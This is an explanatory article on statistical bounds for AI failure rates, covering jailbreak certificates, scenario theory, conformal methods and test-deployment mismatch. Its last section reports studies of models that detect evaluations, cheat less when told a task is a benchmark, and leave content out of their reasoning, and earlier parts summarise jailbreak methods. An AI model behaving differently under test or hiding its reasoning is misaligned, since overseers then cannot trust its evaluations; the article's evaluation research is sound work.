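| gpt-oss-120b | 2.8–20.5% | 10.1–33.7% | 8.6–31.4% | 31.8–60.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21.2–48.8% | 14.6–40.3% | 37.4–66.3% | 39.3–68.2% |
| Mistral Large | 55.4–82.1% | 45.2–73.5% | 65.2–89.2% | 56.5–83.0% |
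| DeepSeek-R1 | 55.4–82.1% | 21.2–48.8% | 72.1–93.5% | 54.3–81.3% |

Wang and colleagues emphasise a lower limit of "over 70%", which refers to DeepSeek-R1's 72.1% for cybercrime with random questions and occasional jailbreaks. This corresponds to 42 or 43 failed conversations out of 50. For Claude Sonnet 4, the same method gave a lower limit of 2.8%, while the adaptive method gave 19.5%. They found that jailbreak texts had little effect on the safer models and steering the conversation often worked better.

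They also compared their lower limits with the success rate of the same 100 questions asked one at a time. For DeepSeek-R1 and cybercrime, the lower limit was more than five percentage points higher in 157 of 160 combinations. When they compared it with a fixed set of five-question conversations instead, the lower limit was that much higher in only 22. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from asking several questions in one conversation rather than from the random sampling.

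Fifty conversations are enough to show that a model is dangerous, but far too few to show that it is safe. Nova Premier had no failures on most of the cybercrime goals with the two methods in the table, yet its upper limit for those goals was still 7.1%, the lowest this design can give. Each model has 272 intervals, and Wang and colleagues did not divide β among them, so at 95% confidence each, about 14 per model could be wrong. Those errors matter little for DeepSeek-R1's median but would matter to someone who picked out the worst single goal.

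The certificates apply only to the distributions that Wang and colleagues chose. In further tests on a single goal, changing the similarity thresholds had little effect on the limits, but longer conversations generally raised them for Llama, DeepSeek and Claude. A low limit for five questions therefore can't be assumed to hold for nine.

Anyone relying on such a certificate therefore needs to know how the testers drew the trials. *Lumos* is a programming language for specifying this. The tester writes a short program that picks random parts of a graph, turns them into prompts and states what counts as an acceptable answer. Lumos then draws independent prompts and calculates the limits. Its developers used it to rewrite the path method from C³LLM, and also applied it to driving scenes and private data. They found that Qwen-VL, a model that interprets images, gave unsafe or incorrect driving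 advice at least 90% of the time in scenes of right turns in the rain. Someone who doubts that those scenes resemble real driving can read the program, change the distribution and rerun the test.

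## Bounding the failure rate after tuning on the test cases

Suppose a red team runs 299 prompts, finds 12 failures and reports them to the developers, who patch the chatbot until it passes all 299. The zero-failure formula, which would put the failure rate at no more than 1% with 95% confidence, no longer applies. It works for a fixed system because one that fails on more than 1% of prompts has less than a 5% chance of passing all 299. But a chatbot that its developers keep patching until it passes is certain to pass, however often it fails on other prompts. If the patch only added a standard refusal for each of the 12 failed prompts, the chatbot would still fail on about 4% of new prompts.

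Most patches do better than that because they fix a weakness that also causes failures on other prompts. The more freely the developers could fit the chatbot to the batch, the less they can claim about new prompts.

### Choosing from a fixed list

Developers have little freedom if they write all the candidate versions beforehand and use the batch only to choose one. Say there are M versions. Each version with a failure rate above ε passes all n trials with probability less than (1 − ε)^n, so the chance that any bad version passes is less than M(1 − ε)^n. The developers can keep a version that passes and claim the limit ε if

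M(1 − ε)^n ≤ β

This amounts to dividing β by the number of versions. Bounding the failure rate at 1% with 95% confidence requires 619 trials without a failure for 25 versions, and 1,673 for a million versions.

*Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2024) uses guarantees of this kind to choose a system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before the user's request. In its example, an organisation has 25 candidate prompts, each combining one of five sets of instructions with one of five sample exchanges. The organisation wants 95% confidence that the 80th percentile of the toxicity score, the level that four answers in five stay below, is at most 0.125. The method uses one set of user queries to calculate an upper limit on this percentile for each candidate, then returns the candidates whose limit is low enough. Because the guarantee covers all the returned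 prompts at once, the organisation can reuse the same queries to pick the most helpful one. The method needs only the model's outputs, so it works with closed models, but the queries must be i.i.d. draws from the deployment distribution.

The developers have to fix the list before they see any results. If they write a 26th prompt after reading the failures, they are in effect choosing from every prompt they might have written, which nobody can count. Counting versions also fails for a numerical setting, such as a threshold between 0 and 1, because it has infinitely many possible values. Scenario theory avoids this problem by instead counting the test cases that determine the final choice.

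### The scenario program

In scenario theory, the developer chooses a design x, which consists of d numbers. Each sampled case rules out the designs that fail on it. The scenario program is to find the best design among those that remain:

minimise cost(x), subject to x passing cases 1, 2, …, n

The developer can choose any quantity to minimize, such as the number of harmless requests that the system refuses. The violation probability V(x) is the probability that design x fails on a new case from the same distribution, so for the chosen design it is the tuned system's failure rate. A support constraint is a sampled case whose removal would change the chosen design.

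Campi and Garatti proved that if the program is convex and the cases are i.i.d., the chosen design x* satisfies

P(V(x*) > ε) ≤ Σ C(n, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(n − i), summing over i from 0 to d − 1

If the sum is at most β, the developer can claim with confidence 1 − β that the tuned system's failure rate is at most ε. The program must have a solution, and the developer needs a fixed rule for choosing between equally good designs. The developer doesn't need to know anything about the distribution of the cases.

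In one example, Campi and Garatti scatter 1,650 random points on a plane and draw the narrowest straight strip that contains them all, measuring the width vertically. The strip's three parameters are its slope, height and width. By the formula, it will contain at least 99% of future points with confidence of about 1 − 10⁻⁵. The best earlier bound gave a meaningless confidence of −47.4 for the same strip.

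The sum is the one in the Clopper-Pearson formula, with d − 1 in place of the number of failures. Tuning d parameters until every trial passes therefore costs as much as seeing d − 1 failures in a fixed system:

| Parameters tuned on the batch | Trials needed for a 1% limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 299 |
| 2 | 473 |
| 3 | 628 |
| 4 | 773 |
| 10 | about 1,570 |

The first parameter costs nothing extra. The second adds 174 trials, and the extra cost then falls slowly, to about 127 for the tenth.

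### Why the bound holds

Campi and Garatti start with problems that always have exactly d support constraints. For any d cases, let α be the violation probability of the design fitted to those cases alone. Since the cases are random, so is α, and the first step is to find its distribution.

Now draw m cases in total, where m is at least d. A particular group of d cases determines the final design if the design fitted to that group passes all the other m − d cases, which happens with probability (1 − α)^(m − d). There are C(m, d) possible groups, all equally likely to be the one that determines the design, and exactly one of them does. Their probabilities therefore add up to 1:

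C(m, d) × average of (1 − α)^(m − d) = 1

This equation must hold for every m ≥ d. The only distribution that satisfies all of these equations is P(α ≤ a) = a^d.

The developer states a false bound if the group that determines the design has an α above ε. With n cases, the probability of this is

C(n, d) ∫ (1 − a)^(n − d) d a^(d − 1) da, integrating from ε to 1

Integration by parts turns this expression into the sum in the theorem. With d = 1, the sum is (1 − ε)^n, the zero-failure formula.

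For these problems the bound is exact, so improving it requires further assumptions. Other convex problems sometimes have fewer than d support constraints. For those, Campi and Garatti draw a ball centred on the chosen design and enlarge it until it touches more constraints. A new case that rules out the design also rules out part of the ball, so a bound for the ball also covers the design. If constraints coincide in a way that breaks this argument, Campi and Garatti shift each one by a small random amount, prove the bound for the shifted problem and let the shifts shrink to zero.

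### What convexity does

The argument fails if more than d cases can be support constraints. Convexity rules this out through Helly's theorem. By this theorem, if a finite collection of convex sets in d dimensions has no point in common, then some d + 1 of those sets have no point in common. *Computing Essential Sets for Convex and Non-convex Scenario Problems* (2019) traces the classical results of scenario theory to this limit on the number of support constraints.

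Each sampled case defines a set, the designs that pass it, and the designs strictly better than the chosen one form one more set. No design is in all of these sets, because otherwise the developer would have chosen it. By Helly's theorem, some d + 1 of the sets have no design in common. The set of better designs must be among them, since all the other sets contain the chosen design. The remaining d sets come from d cases that rule out every better design by themselves. Removing any other case doesn't change the chosen design, so there are at most d support constraints.

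Without convexity, the number of parameters does not limit the number of support constraints. *A general scenario theory for non-convex optimization and decision making* (Campi, Garatti and Ramponi, 2018) illustrates a problem with six constraints in which removing any one allows a better solution, so all six are support constraints. This can happen when the acceptable designs lie in separate regions and each case rules out a different region that would have been better than the one the developer ended up in. In the extreme, every sampled case is a support constraint, however many the developer collects.

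### Two worked examples

Testers run a fixed system 299 times, and a judge scores the severity of each result from 0 to 100. The worst score is 62. The design here is one number, the lowest level that no sampled run exceeds, so d = 1 and the sum has a single term, 0.99^299, which is 4.95%. The testers can say with 95% confidence that a new run will score above 62 with probability at most 1%. A run that does score above 62 could score as high as 100.

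A single strange run might have produced the 62, so the testers may prefer to use the second-worst score as the limit. *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (Calafiore, 2026) gives the exact formula for this case when scores vary continuously. If the testers ignore the r highest scores, the sum runs from i = 0 to r. For the second-worst score, r = 1, and the same claim takes 473 runs.

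In the second example, developers tune ten parameters in a convex problem and want a limit of 1% with β = 10⁻⁶. Smith and colleagues use a simple formula for the number of cases:

n ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d)

This gives 200 × (13.8 + 10), or about 4,760 runs. Solving the exact sum by computer gives 3,260, so developers who rely on the simple formula run 46% more tests than they need. The formula is still useful for a quick estimate, and it never underestimates the number of runs needed.

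As with a fixed system, a smaller β adds few cases and a smaller ε adds many. In Campi and Garatti's table for ten parameters and β = 10⁻⁵, a limit of ε = 1% takes 2,942 cases. Lowering β to 10⁻⁶ adds only 318 cases, while lowering ε to 0.1% instead raises the total to 29,513. In *Inner Approximations of Stochastic Programs for Data-driven Stochastic Barrier Function Design* (2023), Mathiesen, Romao and colleagues consider a β as low as 10⁻⁹, which they call the gold standard in aviation.

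A very small β is useful only if the assumptions are about as certain as the stated confidence level. If there is a one in ten chance that the runs were not independent, nobody should be 99.9999% confident in the result.

### Which parts of an AI system fit

Developers can tune a refusal threshold on the test cases and still bound the failure rate. Suppose a classifier gives every request a risk score, and the chatbot refuses any request that scores t or more. The developers want t to be as high as possible, so that the chatbot refuses few harmless requests, but they also want no harmful answers in the sample. The best t is therefore the lowest score among the sampled requests that would otherwise get a harmful answer. With t chosen this way, 299 sampled requests are enough for a 1% limit on the share of all requests that get a harmful answer, provided the developers froze the classifier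 and the model beforehand and trained neither on these requests.

A linear filter also fits this method but needs more prompts. Zhu and Han convert each prompt into a long list of numbers called an embedding, multiply each number by a weight and add the results. The filter blocks a prompt if the total is negative. They solve for the smallest weights that put every sampled prompt on the correct side of zero with some room to spare. Each prompt adds one linear condition on the weights, so the problem is convex, and d is the number of weights. With 768 weights, a common embedding size, a 1% limit at β = 10⁻⁶ takes about 91,000 labelled prompts. The limit holds only for the distribution those prompts came from, which attackers may change once they meet the filter.

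If no set of weights gets every sampled prompt right, the program has no solution. The developers can then drop some prompts, but choosing which ones to drop weakens the guarantee. *Zono-Conformal Prediction* (Lützow, Eichelbeck and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the theorem for this situation. When the developers drop r prompts, the sum runs up to r + d − 1 and is multiplied by C(r + d − 1, r). With ten parameters and two dropped prompts, the multiplier is 55.

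The weights of a retrained neural network do not meet these conditions. The problem isn't convex, since averaging the weights of two good networks often produces a bad one. Even if it were convex, Llama 3.1 8B has about eight billion weights, so limiting the failure rate to 1% would take around 800 billion test cases. The text of a system prompt doesn't meet the conditions either, because it is not a list of numbers that a developer can average. Developers who change the weights or the prompt need another way to support a claim about the failure rate.

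### Testing on a fresh batch

The simplest way to bound the failure rate is to tune on one batch of test cases and test on another. Once the developers freeze the patched system and draw a fresh batch, the fixed-system bound applies, however they did the tuning. Showing that the failure rate is at most 1% takes 299 trials without a failure at 95% confidence, or 1,375 at 99.9999% confidence (β = 10⁻⁶). These trials are in addition to the tuning cases, but the number needed no longer depends on how many of the network's eight billion weights the developers tuned.

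The fresh batch can also reveal failures, unlike the tuning batch, which the developers patched the chatbot to pass. If the patched chatbot still fails on 0.5% of prompts, there is a 78% chance that 299 new prompts will include at least one failure. If a failure appears, the developers can report a higher upper limit on the failure rate. If they patch the failure instead, the batch becomes part of the tuning data, and they need another fresh batch to test the new version.

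Repeating this until a batch has no failures gives a bad system several chances to pass. Smith and colleagues face this problem with their drone controller. Their program searches for a region of starting positions from which the drone flies safely. It simulates flights from random positions in a candidate region, shrinks the region to exclude any that fail, and repeats with new positions until none fail. Smith and colleagues treat only the last round as a test and the earlier ones as part of constructing the region, and they leave a guarantee for the whole loop to future work. Such a guarantee is possible if the program fixes the maximum number of rounds in advance and divides β among them, as a team does when it plans several looks at one batch.

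*On Repetitive Scenario Design* uses the loop as its method. It fits a design to one sample, tests it on another and repeats both steps if the design fails. A smaller design sample reduces the work in each round but increases the expected number of rounds, and the paper calculates this trade-off exactly.

A fresh batch of test cases seems the best choice whenever more are easy to get. But if each trial is a week-long attack by human experts, a team may want to use the same trials for tuning and for the final claim.

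### Counting the cases that shaped the system

Campi, Garatti and Ramponi make this possible without convexity by counting support constraints after the tuning is finished. In their formula, k is not a number of failures. It is the size of a group of cases which would have produced the same system by themselves, had the developers applied the same tuning procedure to that group alone. The final system must pass all n cases. Its failure rate is then, with confidence 1 − β, at most

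ε = 1 − (β/(n C(n, k)))^(1/(n − k))

The formula comes from an argument much like the one for a fixed list. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k cases, and each choice leads to one system. If that system's failure rate is above ε, it passes the other n − k cases with probability less than (1 − ε)^(n − k). The chance that at least one choice of k cases leads to a bad system that passes the rest is therefore less than C(n, k)(1 − ε)^(n − k). Since nobody knows k in advance, Campi and colleagues allow an error probability of β/n for each possible value from 0 to n − 1. Setting C(n, k)(1 − ε)^(n − k) equal to β/n and solving for ε gives the formula.

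With n = 1,000, k = 5 and β = 10⁻⁶, the limit is about 4.9%. The table compares it with other results from 1,000 cases at the same confidence:

| How the developers used the 1,000 cases | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| Tested a frozen system, no failures | 1.4% |
| Tuned 5 parameters, convex problem | 2.3% |
| Non-convex tuning, k = 5 | 4.9% |
| Non-convex tuning, k = 11 | 7.7% |
| Non-convex tuning, k = 50 | 20% |
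| Non-convex tuning, k = 500 | 76% |

The limit for k = 5 is about twice the convex limit because it holds without any assumption about the shape of the problem. Developers also can't be sure in advance how many cases they will need, because they learn k only at the end.

Counting after the fit can also give a tighter bound for convex problems with many parameters. Suppose developers fit the filter with 768 weights to 10,000 prompts, and 40 of those prompts are enough to produce the same weights. At β = 10⁻⁶, the formula based on k, with k = 40, limits the failure rate to 2.8%. The convex bound has to allow for 768 support constraints, so its limit is about 9%.

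To find a small group, Campi and colleagues suggest removing cases one at a time and rerunning the tuning. If the result is the same, the case stays out. The n reruns are quick for a filter but take a great deal of compute for a large model. The guarantee is still valid if the group is larger than necessary, but it is looser.

The method suits an automatic patching loop particularly well. For example, a program might go through 1,000 test cases in order, stop at the first failure, apply a patch based on that case alone and start again from the top. If the system passes every case after five patches, running the program on just the five cases that triggered them would produce the same patches in the same order, so k = 5. The patch can be anything, including retraining the network on the failed cases, as long as the same cases always lead to the same system. Human developers rarely meet this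 condition. If they read all 1,000 results before writing a patch, every case may have influenced them, and they can't show that k is small.

Ordinary training doesn't meet it either. Each training example changes the network's weights slightly, so removing almost any of them would produce a different network. That puts k close to n and the limit close to 100%. *Scenario-Based Motion Planning with Bounded Probability of Collision* (2023) analyses algorithms that reach their answer step by step and identifies the cases that affect each step. Some of these cases may not affect the final answer, so the count can be too high, but it still gives a valid bound. For a network trained on every example, this count is also close to n, so the bound is still close to 100%.

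Text prompts add a complication, because the same prompt can appear twice in a sample. If both copies force the same patch, removing both would change the system but removing only one would not, so neither is a support constraint by the usual definition. Coppola, Peruffo and Mazo (2024), in *Data-Driven Abstractions for Control Systems via Random Exploration*, meet a similar problem with discrete data. They use the version of the theory that counts the data points in the smallest subset giving the same decision, which here would include one of the two copies.

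"Wait-and-judge", the method of judging a design by the support constraints it turns out to have, began with convex problems. Garatti shows in *Non-convex scenario optimization* that the method's fundamental results still hold without convexity.

### Average guarantees from conformal prediction

Many AI researchers would approach the severity example through conformal prediction, a family of methods that use the scores of past cases to set a limit on the next score. Suppose 299 past runs and one new run are exchangeable, though not necessarily independent, and no two scores are equal. Each of the 300 runs is then equally likely to have the highest score, so the new run exceeds the previous worst with probability 1/300, or 0.33%.

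The figure is an average over all the batches the testers might have drawn, as well as over the new run. A batch that contains an unusually severe run gives a limit that new runs rarely exceed, while other batches give limits that new runs exceed often. To get an average of 1%, the testers need only 99 runs, since 1/(99 + 1) = 1%. But in 37% of batches of that size, the limit has a true exceedance rate above 1%. With 299 i.i.d. runs, that share falls below 5%, so the testers can be more confident in the limit from their particular batch.

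Calafiore extends the average guarantee to tuned systems. Suppose the developers added the new case to the batch and repeated the tuning with all n + 1 cases. The original system can fail on the new case only if, in the enlarged batch, that case is one of the r cases the developers set aside or one of the k cases that determine the system. If it were neither, both tunings would produce the same system, and that system would pass the case. By exchangeability, the new case is no more likely than any other to be among these r + k, so the failure rate is at most (r + k)/(n + 1) on average. With k = 10, r = 0 and n = 3,260, this bound is 0.31%, compared with the 1% limit that holds in all but one in a million batches.

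The two fields had developed much of this separately. O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025) showed in *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* that choosing a conformal limit is a scenario program with one parameter and some discarded cases. They recovered the standard conformal guarantee from scenario theory's result on the average failure rate. They also recovered the high-confidence version, which conformal researchers call "calibration-conditional", from scenario theory's result on the full distribution of the failure rate.

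Conformal methods usually need two sets of data, one to model the errors and another to set the limit, the same division as between a tuning batch and a fresh one. Lützow and colleagues need only one set because they combine the two steps in a single convex program and use scenario theory for the guarantee. In their experiments, the predictions were less cautious than those of standard conformal methods and about as accurate on test data.

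An average guarantee suits a company that sets thresholds for hundreds of products and cares about the overall number of failures. It gives weaker support for deciding whether to release a single model, because that decision rests on one batch. For a release decision, the high-confidence guarantee seems worth the extra trials.

### When refusing is the only way to meet the target

Conformal risk control extends the approach to other losses, such as the share of fields a model fills in incorrectly. It is often used for abstention, where the system answers only when its confidence score is above a threshold. The original method limits the average loss. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) uses a high-confidence version for i.i.d. data and examines when it can succeed.

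Kotte's procedure tries 200 thresholds on the same batch, starting with the strictest. It tests whether the error rate among the answered cases is low enough at each threshold, and stops at the first one that fails. The developer uses the last threshold that passed. The developer doesn't need to divide β by 200, because the procedure can certify a bad threshold only if it wrongly passes the first bad one in the sequence, which happens with probability at most β. Unlike the basic scenario program, this procedure doesn't require every sampled case to pass.

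But no procedure can make a threshold do more than withhold answers. Let p be the model's failure rate if it answers everything, ε the target for the cases it does answer, and a the share it declines. At best, every declined case would have been a failure. The total failure rate p then consists of a from the declined cases and at most ε(1 − a) from the others, so p ≤ a + ε(1 − a). Rearranging gives the minimum share of cases that the system has to decline:

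a ≥ (p − ε)/(1 − ε)

Kotte calculates that a model with 72 billion parameters, which had a 24% error rate when extracting names from news text, must decline at least 15.6% of cases to meet a 10% error target. The minimum is 78% on a set of factual questions where several smaller models had an average error rate of 80%. Only a better model would lower these figures, not more calibration data or a better statistical bound.

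This limit matters less for rare harmful answers. A chatbot that fails on 5% of requests could in principle reach a 1% target by declining about 4% of them, provided its score ranks every failure above every acceptable answer. If the score contains no information about failures, the only valid choice is to decline everything. The quality of the score is therefore more likely to limit developers of a safety filter than Kotte's minimum is.

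Kotte tried the method on six open models released in 2024 and 2025, with eight datasets and up to six confidence scores. Across 716 combinations, the simplest bound certified a threshold at strict targets in 51, and a bound based on betting did so in 80. Kotte then set thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another in 16 pairings where the model's error rate was above the target. The system missed its target in 14.

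## Checking independence and the match between tests and real use

The bounds described so far require independent trials and apply only to the distribution the testers sampled from. Even if nobody attacks the system, the trials may be dependent, and real use may differ from that distribution.

### Trials that fail together

Red teams often write a few templates, such as "You are a novelist. Explain how your villain would make …", and complete each one in many ways. If the novelist framing works once, it will probably work again, so prompts from the same template tend to pass or fail together. Repeated responses to a single prompt also tend to pass or fail together.

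The intra-cluster correlation, ρ, measures this tendency from 0, where the trials are independent, to 1, where all prompts from one template have the same outcome. When failures are rare and one prompt from a template fails, ρ is roughly the probability that another does too. Both of the invented chatbots fail on 1% of responses, but ρ between responses to the same prompt is 0.09 for the one that fails occasionally on a tenth of prompts and 1 for the one that always fails on the same 1% of prompts.

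Correlation makes the observed failure rate less precise. A single trial has variance p(1 − p), and two trials from the same template have covariance ρp(1 − p). Adding up the m variances and m(m − 1) covariances for m prompts from one template gives

mp(1 − p)[1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Without correlation, the total would be mp(1 − p). The factor in square brackets is called the design effect in survey statistics. Dividing n by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent trials needed to estimate the failure rate equally precisely.

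Suppose a red team writes 12 templates and completes each in 25 ways, giving 300 prompts. If ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, and the effective sample size is 300/3.4, or about 88. With 30 templates and 10 prompts from each, the design effect would be 1.9 and the effective sample size about 158.

### A better model for clean batches

A team whose 300 prompts all pass, but whose effective sample size is 88.2, might put 88 into the Clopper-Pearson formula and report an upper limit of 3.3% instead of 1%. Kaur advises against this. The formula requires a whole number of independent trials, while the effective size is calculated from variance and usually isn't a whole number. The upper limit after a batch with no failures depends on the probability of such a batch, which variance alone doesn't determine.

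Kaur prefers a beta-binomial model, which gives each template its own failure rate, drawn at random from a beta distribution with mean p. The probability that all m prompts from one template pass is

Π (b + j)/(a + b + j), multiplying over j from 0 to m − 1

where a = p(1 − ρ)/ρ and b = (1 − p)(1 − ρ)/ρ. With p = 1% and ρ = 0.1, the first prompt from a template passes with probability 99%. If the first 24 pass, the template is probably one of the safer ones, and the 25th passes with probability 99.7%. Later prompts from the same template therefore provide less evidence than the first, though they still provide some.

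To get the upper limit for 12 templates, the team raises this product to the 12th power and finds the p at which the result equals 5%. The table compares the two methods for 300 clean prompts:

| Correlation ρ | Effective sample size | Limit using the effective size | Beta-binomial limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 88 | 3.3% | 2.0% |
| 0.5 | 23 | 12.2% | 6.5% |
| 1 | 12 | 22.1% | 22.1% |

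The shortcut is too pessimistic here. It also has no clear meaning once any prompts fail, because one failure in 300 correlated prompts doesn't correspond to a whole number of failures in 88.2 independent ones. The beta-binomial model handles whole numbers of failures, but it assumes a particular spread of risk across templates. With a true failure rate of 1% and ρ = 0.1, the model gives a 23% chance that all 300 prompts pass. If about 9% of templates carried all the risk instead, the chance would be 34% with the same failure rate and ρ.

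The value of ρ is a bigger problem. Under Kaur's reporting template, the team gives either an estimate from the run or an upper bound, but a run without failures contains no information about whether failures cluster. The team has to take ρ from an earlier version or a weaker model and hope it still applies. If it can't defend any value below 1, it has to count prompt templates rather than individual prompts, and 12 templates without failures can't support a failure-rate limit below 22%.

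New templates therefore add more information than new completions of old ones. Establishing a 1% limit takes 299 prompts if each comes from a different template. If ρ is known to be 0.1, it takes 360 prompts with five from each of 72 templates, or 625 with 25 from each of 25 templates.

All of this assumes that the claim covers templates the team might have written but didn't. A claim about only the 12 templates in the test would be too narrow for most readers of a safety report, but the ordinary 1% limit would hold for it if each template is equally likely and the team filled them in at random.

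### A clean test on the wrong inputs

Suppose a chatbot refuses every harmful request in English and complies with every one in Portuguese. Testers draw 2,995 harmful requests from a collection in which one in 100,000 is in Portuguese. There is a 97% chance that the chatbot refuses them all, in which case the testers correctly report that the failure rate on their test distribution is at most 0.1%. A company in Brazil then adopts the chatbot, and 99% of the harmful requests it receives are in Portuguese, so the failure rate on those harmful requests is 99%.

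The same construction works for any batch size. Kaur places all the failures in a region of inputs whose probability can be arbitrarily close to zero in testing and arbitrarily close to one in deployment. A clean test therefore puts no upper limit on the deployment failure rate unless the testers assume something about how the two distributions are related.

### Two assumptions that restore a bound

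Let T(x) be the probability of input x in the test distribution, D(x) its probability in deployment, and r(x) the probability that the system fails on it. The two failure rates are

p_test = Σ r(x)T(x) and p_deploy = Σ r(x)D(x), summing over all inputs

Subtracting the first from the second gives

p_deploy − p_test = Σ r(x)[D(x) − T(x)]

Since r(x) lies between 0 and 1, this sum is largest when the system always fails on inputs that are more common in deployment than in the test and never fails on the others. The sum is then the total variation distance between the two distributions, the largest difference between the probabilities that they assign to any one set of inputs. Therefore

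p_deploy ≤ p_test + total variation distance

If 98% of real requests follow the test distribution and 2% come from a new feature that nobody tested, the distance between the test and real distributions is at most 2%. A 0.1% bound on the failure rate in testing then becomes a 2.1% bound in deployment. More testing on the old distribution can reduce only the 0.1%, so this method suits claims about fairly common failures.

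Testers also have trouble showing that the distance is small. If a classifier can tell test prompts from real ones 70% of the time in an equal mixture, the distance is at least 0.4. But if the classifier does no better than guessing, the distance could still be large, because a better classifier might succeed.

The second assumption limits a ratio instead. Suppose no input is more than M times as likely in deployment as in the test, so that D(x) ≤ M·T(x) for every x. Then

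p_deploy = Σ r(x)D(x) ≤ M Σ r(x)T(x) = M·p_test

With M = 50, a test bound of 0.1% becomes a deployment bound of 5%. To get a deployment bound of 0.1%, the testers would need a test bound of 0.002%, which takes about 150,000 clean trials instead of 2,995.

The ratio bound works for very rare failures, unlike the bound based on total variation distance, but it gives no guarantee if any possible deployment input has no chance of appearing in the test. Testers can account for such inputs by adding a term to the bound. If a share δ of real requests falls outside the set where the ratio is at most M, those requests add at most δ to the failure rate, so the bound becomes M·p_test + δ. With δ = 1%, the 5% in the example rises to 6%.

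### What could support a value of M

Testers can get a first estimate of M by comparing each category's share of real use with its share of the test. If coding requests make up half of real use but only 1% of the test, M must be at least 50. M could be higher, because the requests within a category can also differ. For example, a test might contain the right share of coding requests but hardly any that ask an agent to delete files. Testers who estimate the shares from a sample of logs have to reserve part of β for the risk that those estimates are wrong.

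Including real traffic in the test gives a much firmer limit on M. If each test prompt has a 2% chance of being a random draw from deployment, T(x) is at least 0.02·D(x) for every input, so M is at most 50 whatever the other 98% contains. But about 60 of the 2,995 prompts would then be real requests. If all 60 pass, they alone support a 4.9% limit on the failure rate, slightly better than the 5% obtained using M. It therefore makes sense to draw more real requests and bound their failure rate directly.

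Before release, developers have no deployment traffic to sample. They can use requests to an earlier model, but users may ask a more capable model for different things. Restrictions built into the product can help, because testers can cover the deployment distribution of a tool that accepts only a postcode and a date. A general chatbot has no such limit. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists simulations of deployment alongside fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits. A simulation can bring the test closer to real use, but developers can't get a value of M from it unless someone can also bound what it leaves out.

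### Benchmarks compared with real traffic

Kaur measured how closely two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, resemble what people actually ask chatbots. The comparison used all of AdvBench, 400 prompts from HarmBench and 9,089 opening messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Kaur converted each prompt into numbers in two ways, one based on the words it contains and the other on a neural network's representation of its meaning.

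Benchmark prompts had an average similarity to one another of 0.18 by the first method and 0.19 by the second, but their similarity to real messages was only 0.057 and 0.055. The benchmarks also differed from real messages on two other measures, which compare whole collections. On those measures, AdvBench and HarmBench were about as far from each other as from real messages, so agreement between their results wouldn't show that either represents deployment.

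The gap is unsurprising, because most people don't ask chatbots how to build bombs. But none of these figures is a total variation distance or a value of M. A system can fail equally often on two sets of prompts that have low average similarity, and two sets can look alike even when one rare, dangerous request is a thousand times more common in one of them.

Kaur also limits the conclusion to ordinary use. Real traffic includes some deliberate attacks, in many languages and disguises, and a benchmark of harmful requests could be close to those attacks even if it is far from everyday messages. Checking how close it is to them would require a large collection of real attack traffic, and Kaur knows of no public one. Building one seems more useful than adding another thousand prompts to AdvBench, although attackers' methods would keep changing after its release.

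### Systems that recognise tests

Both linking assumptions require r(x) to be the same in testing and deployment. If a system behaves differently when it detects signs of testing, its failure rates in testing and deployment can differ even on identical requests, and matching the inputs won't remove the difference.

Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, has studied how easily monitors can catch misbehaving AI agents. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several of the properties that let monitors do this are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that some were weakening faster than they had expected. According to a Chinese news report on the findings,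 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), in 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

A system can consider that it might be in a test without behaving differently as a result. But suppose, as a worst case, that it suspects a test in 96% of trials and never fails in those. If 2,995 trials produce no failures, only about 120 of them provide evidence about how the system behaves when it does not suspect a test. The upper limit on its failure rate in that situation is then 2.5%, rather than the 0.1% calculated from all the trials.

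Anthropic has looked for signs that Mythos 5.2 makes different choices when it suspects it is being tested. Investigators examined the model's internal activity during simulated audits, and another model scored how strongly that activity linked awareness of a test to a particular decision. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that 43% of transcripts scored high enough to indicate such a link, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of whether the awareness makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Correcting a failure rate for this awareness would require both the direction and the size of its effect.

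In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 (the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2) a task that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when peralice added a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the result very tentative because it comes from a couple of days' work on a single task.

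*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), from OpenAI, reports a gap in the opposite direction. All six models studied handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test had no significant effect, but telling it what the test measured did. Naming the wrong objective shifted its performance in the opposite direction from naming the right one. This may explain why peralice's line had such a large effect on Fable 5.2, since it mentioned behaviour as well as the benchmark.

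A failure rate from a test can therefore be too high or too low, so testers can't assume that it errs on the safe side. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports a finding by the research group Neo Research that two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, can tell when someone is evaluating them, as some American models can.

A model may suspect a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning, so keeping only the trials with no such mention is not a reliable way to exclude those in which it did. AISI found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they still struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words.

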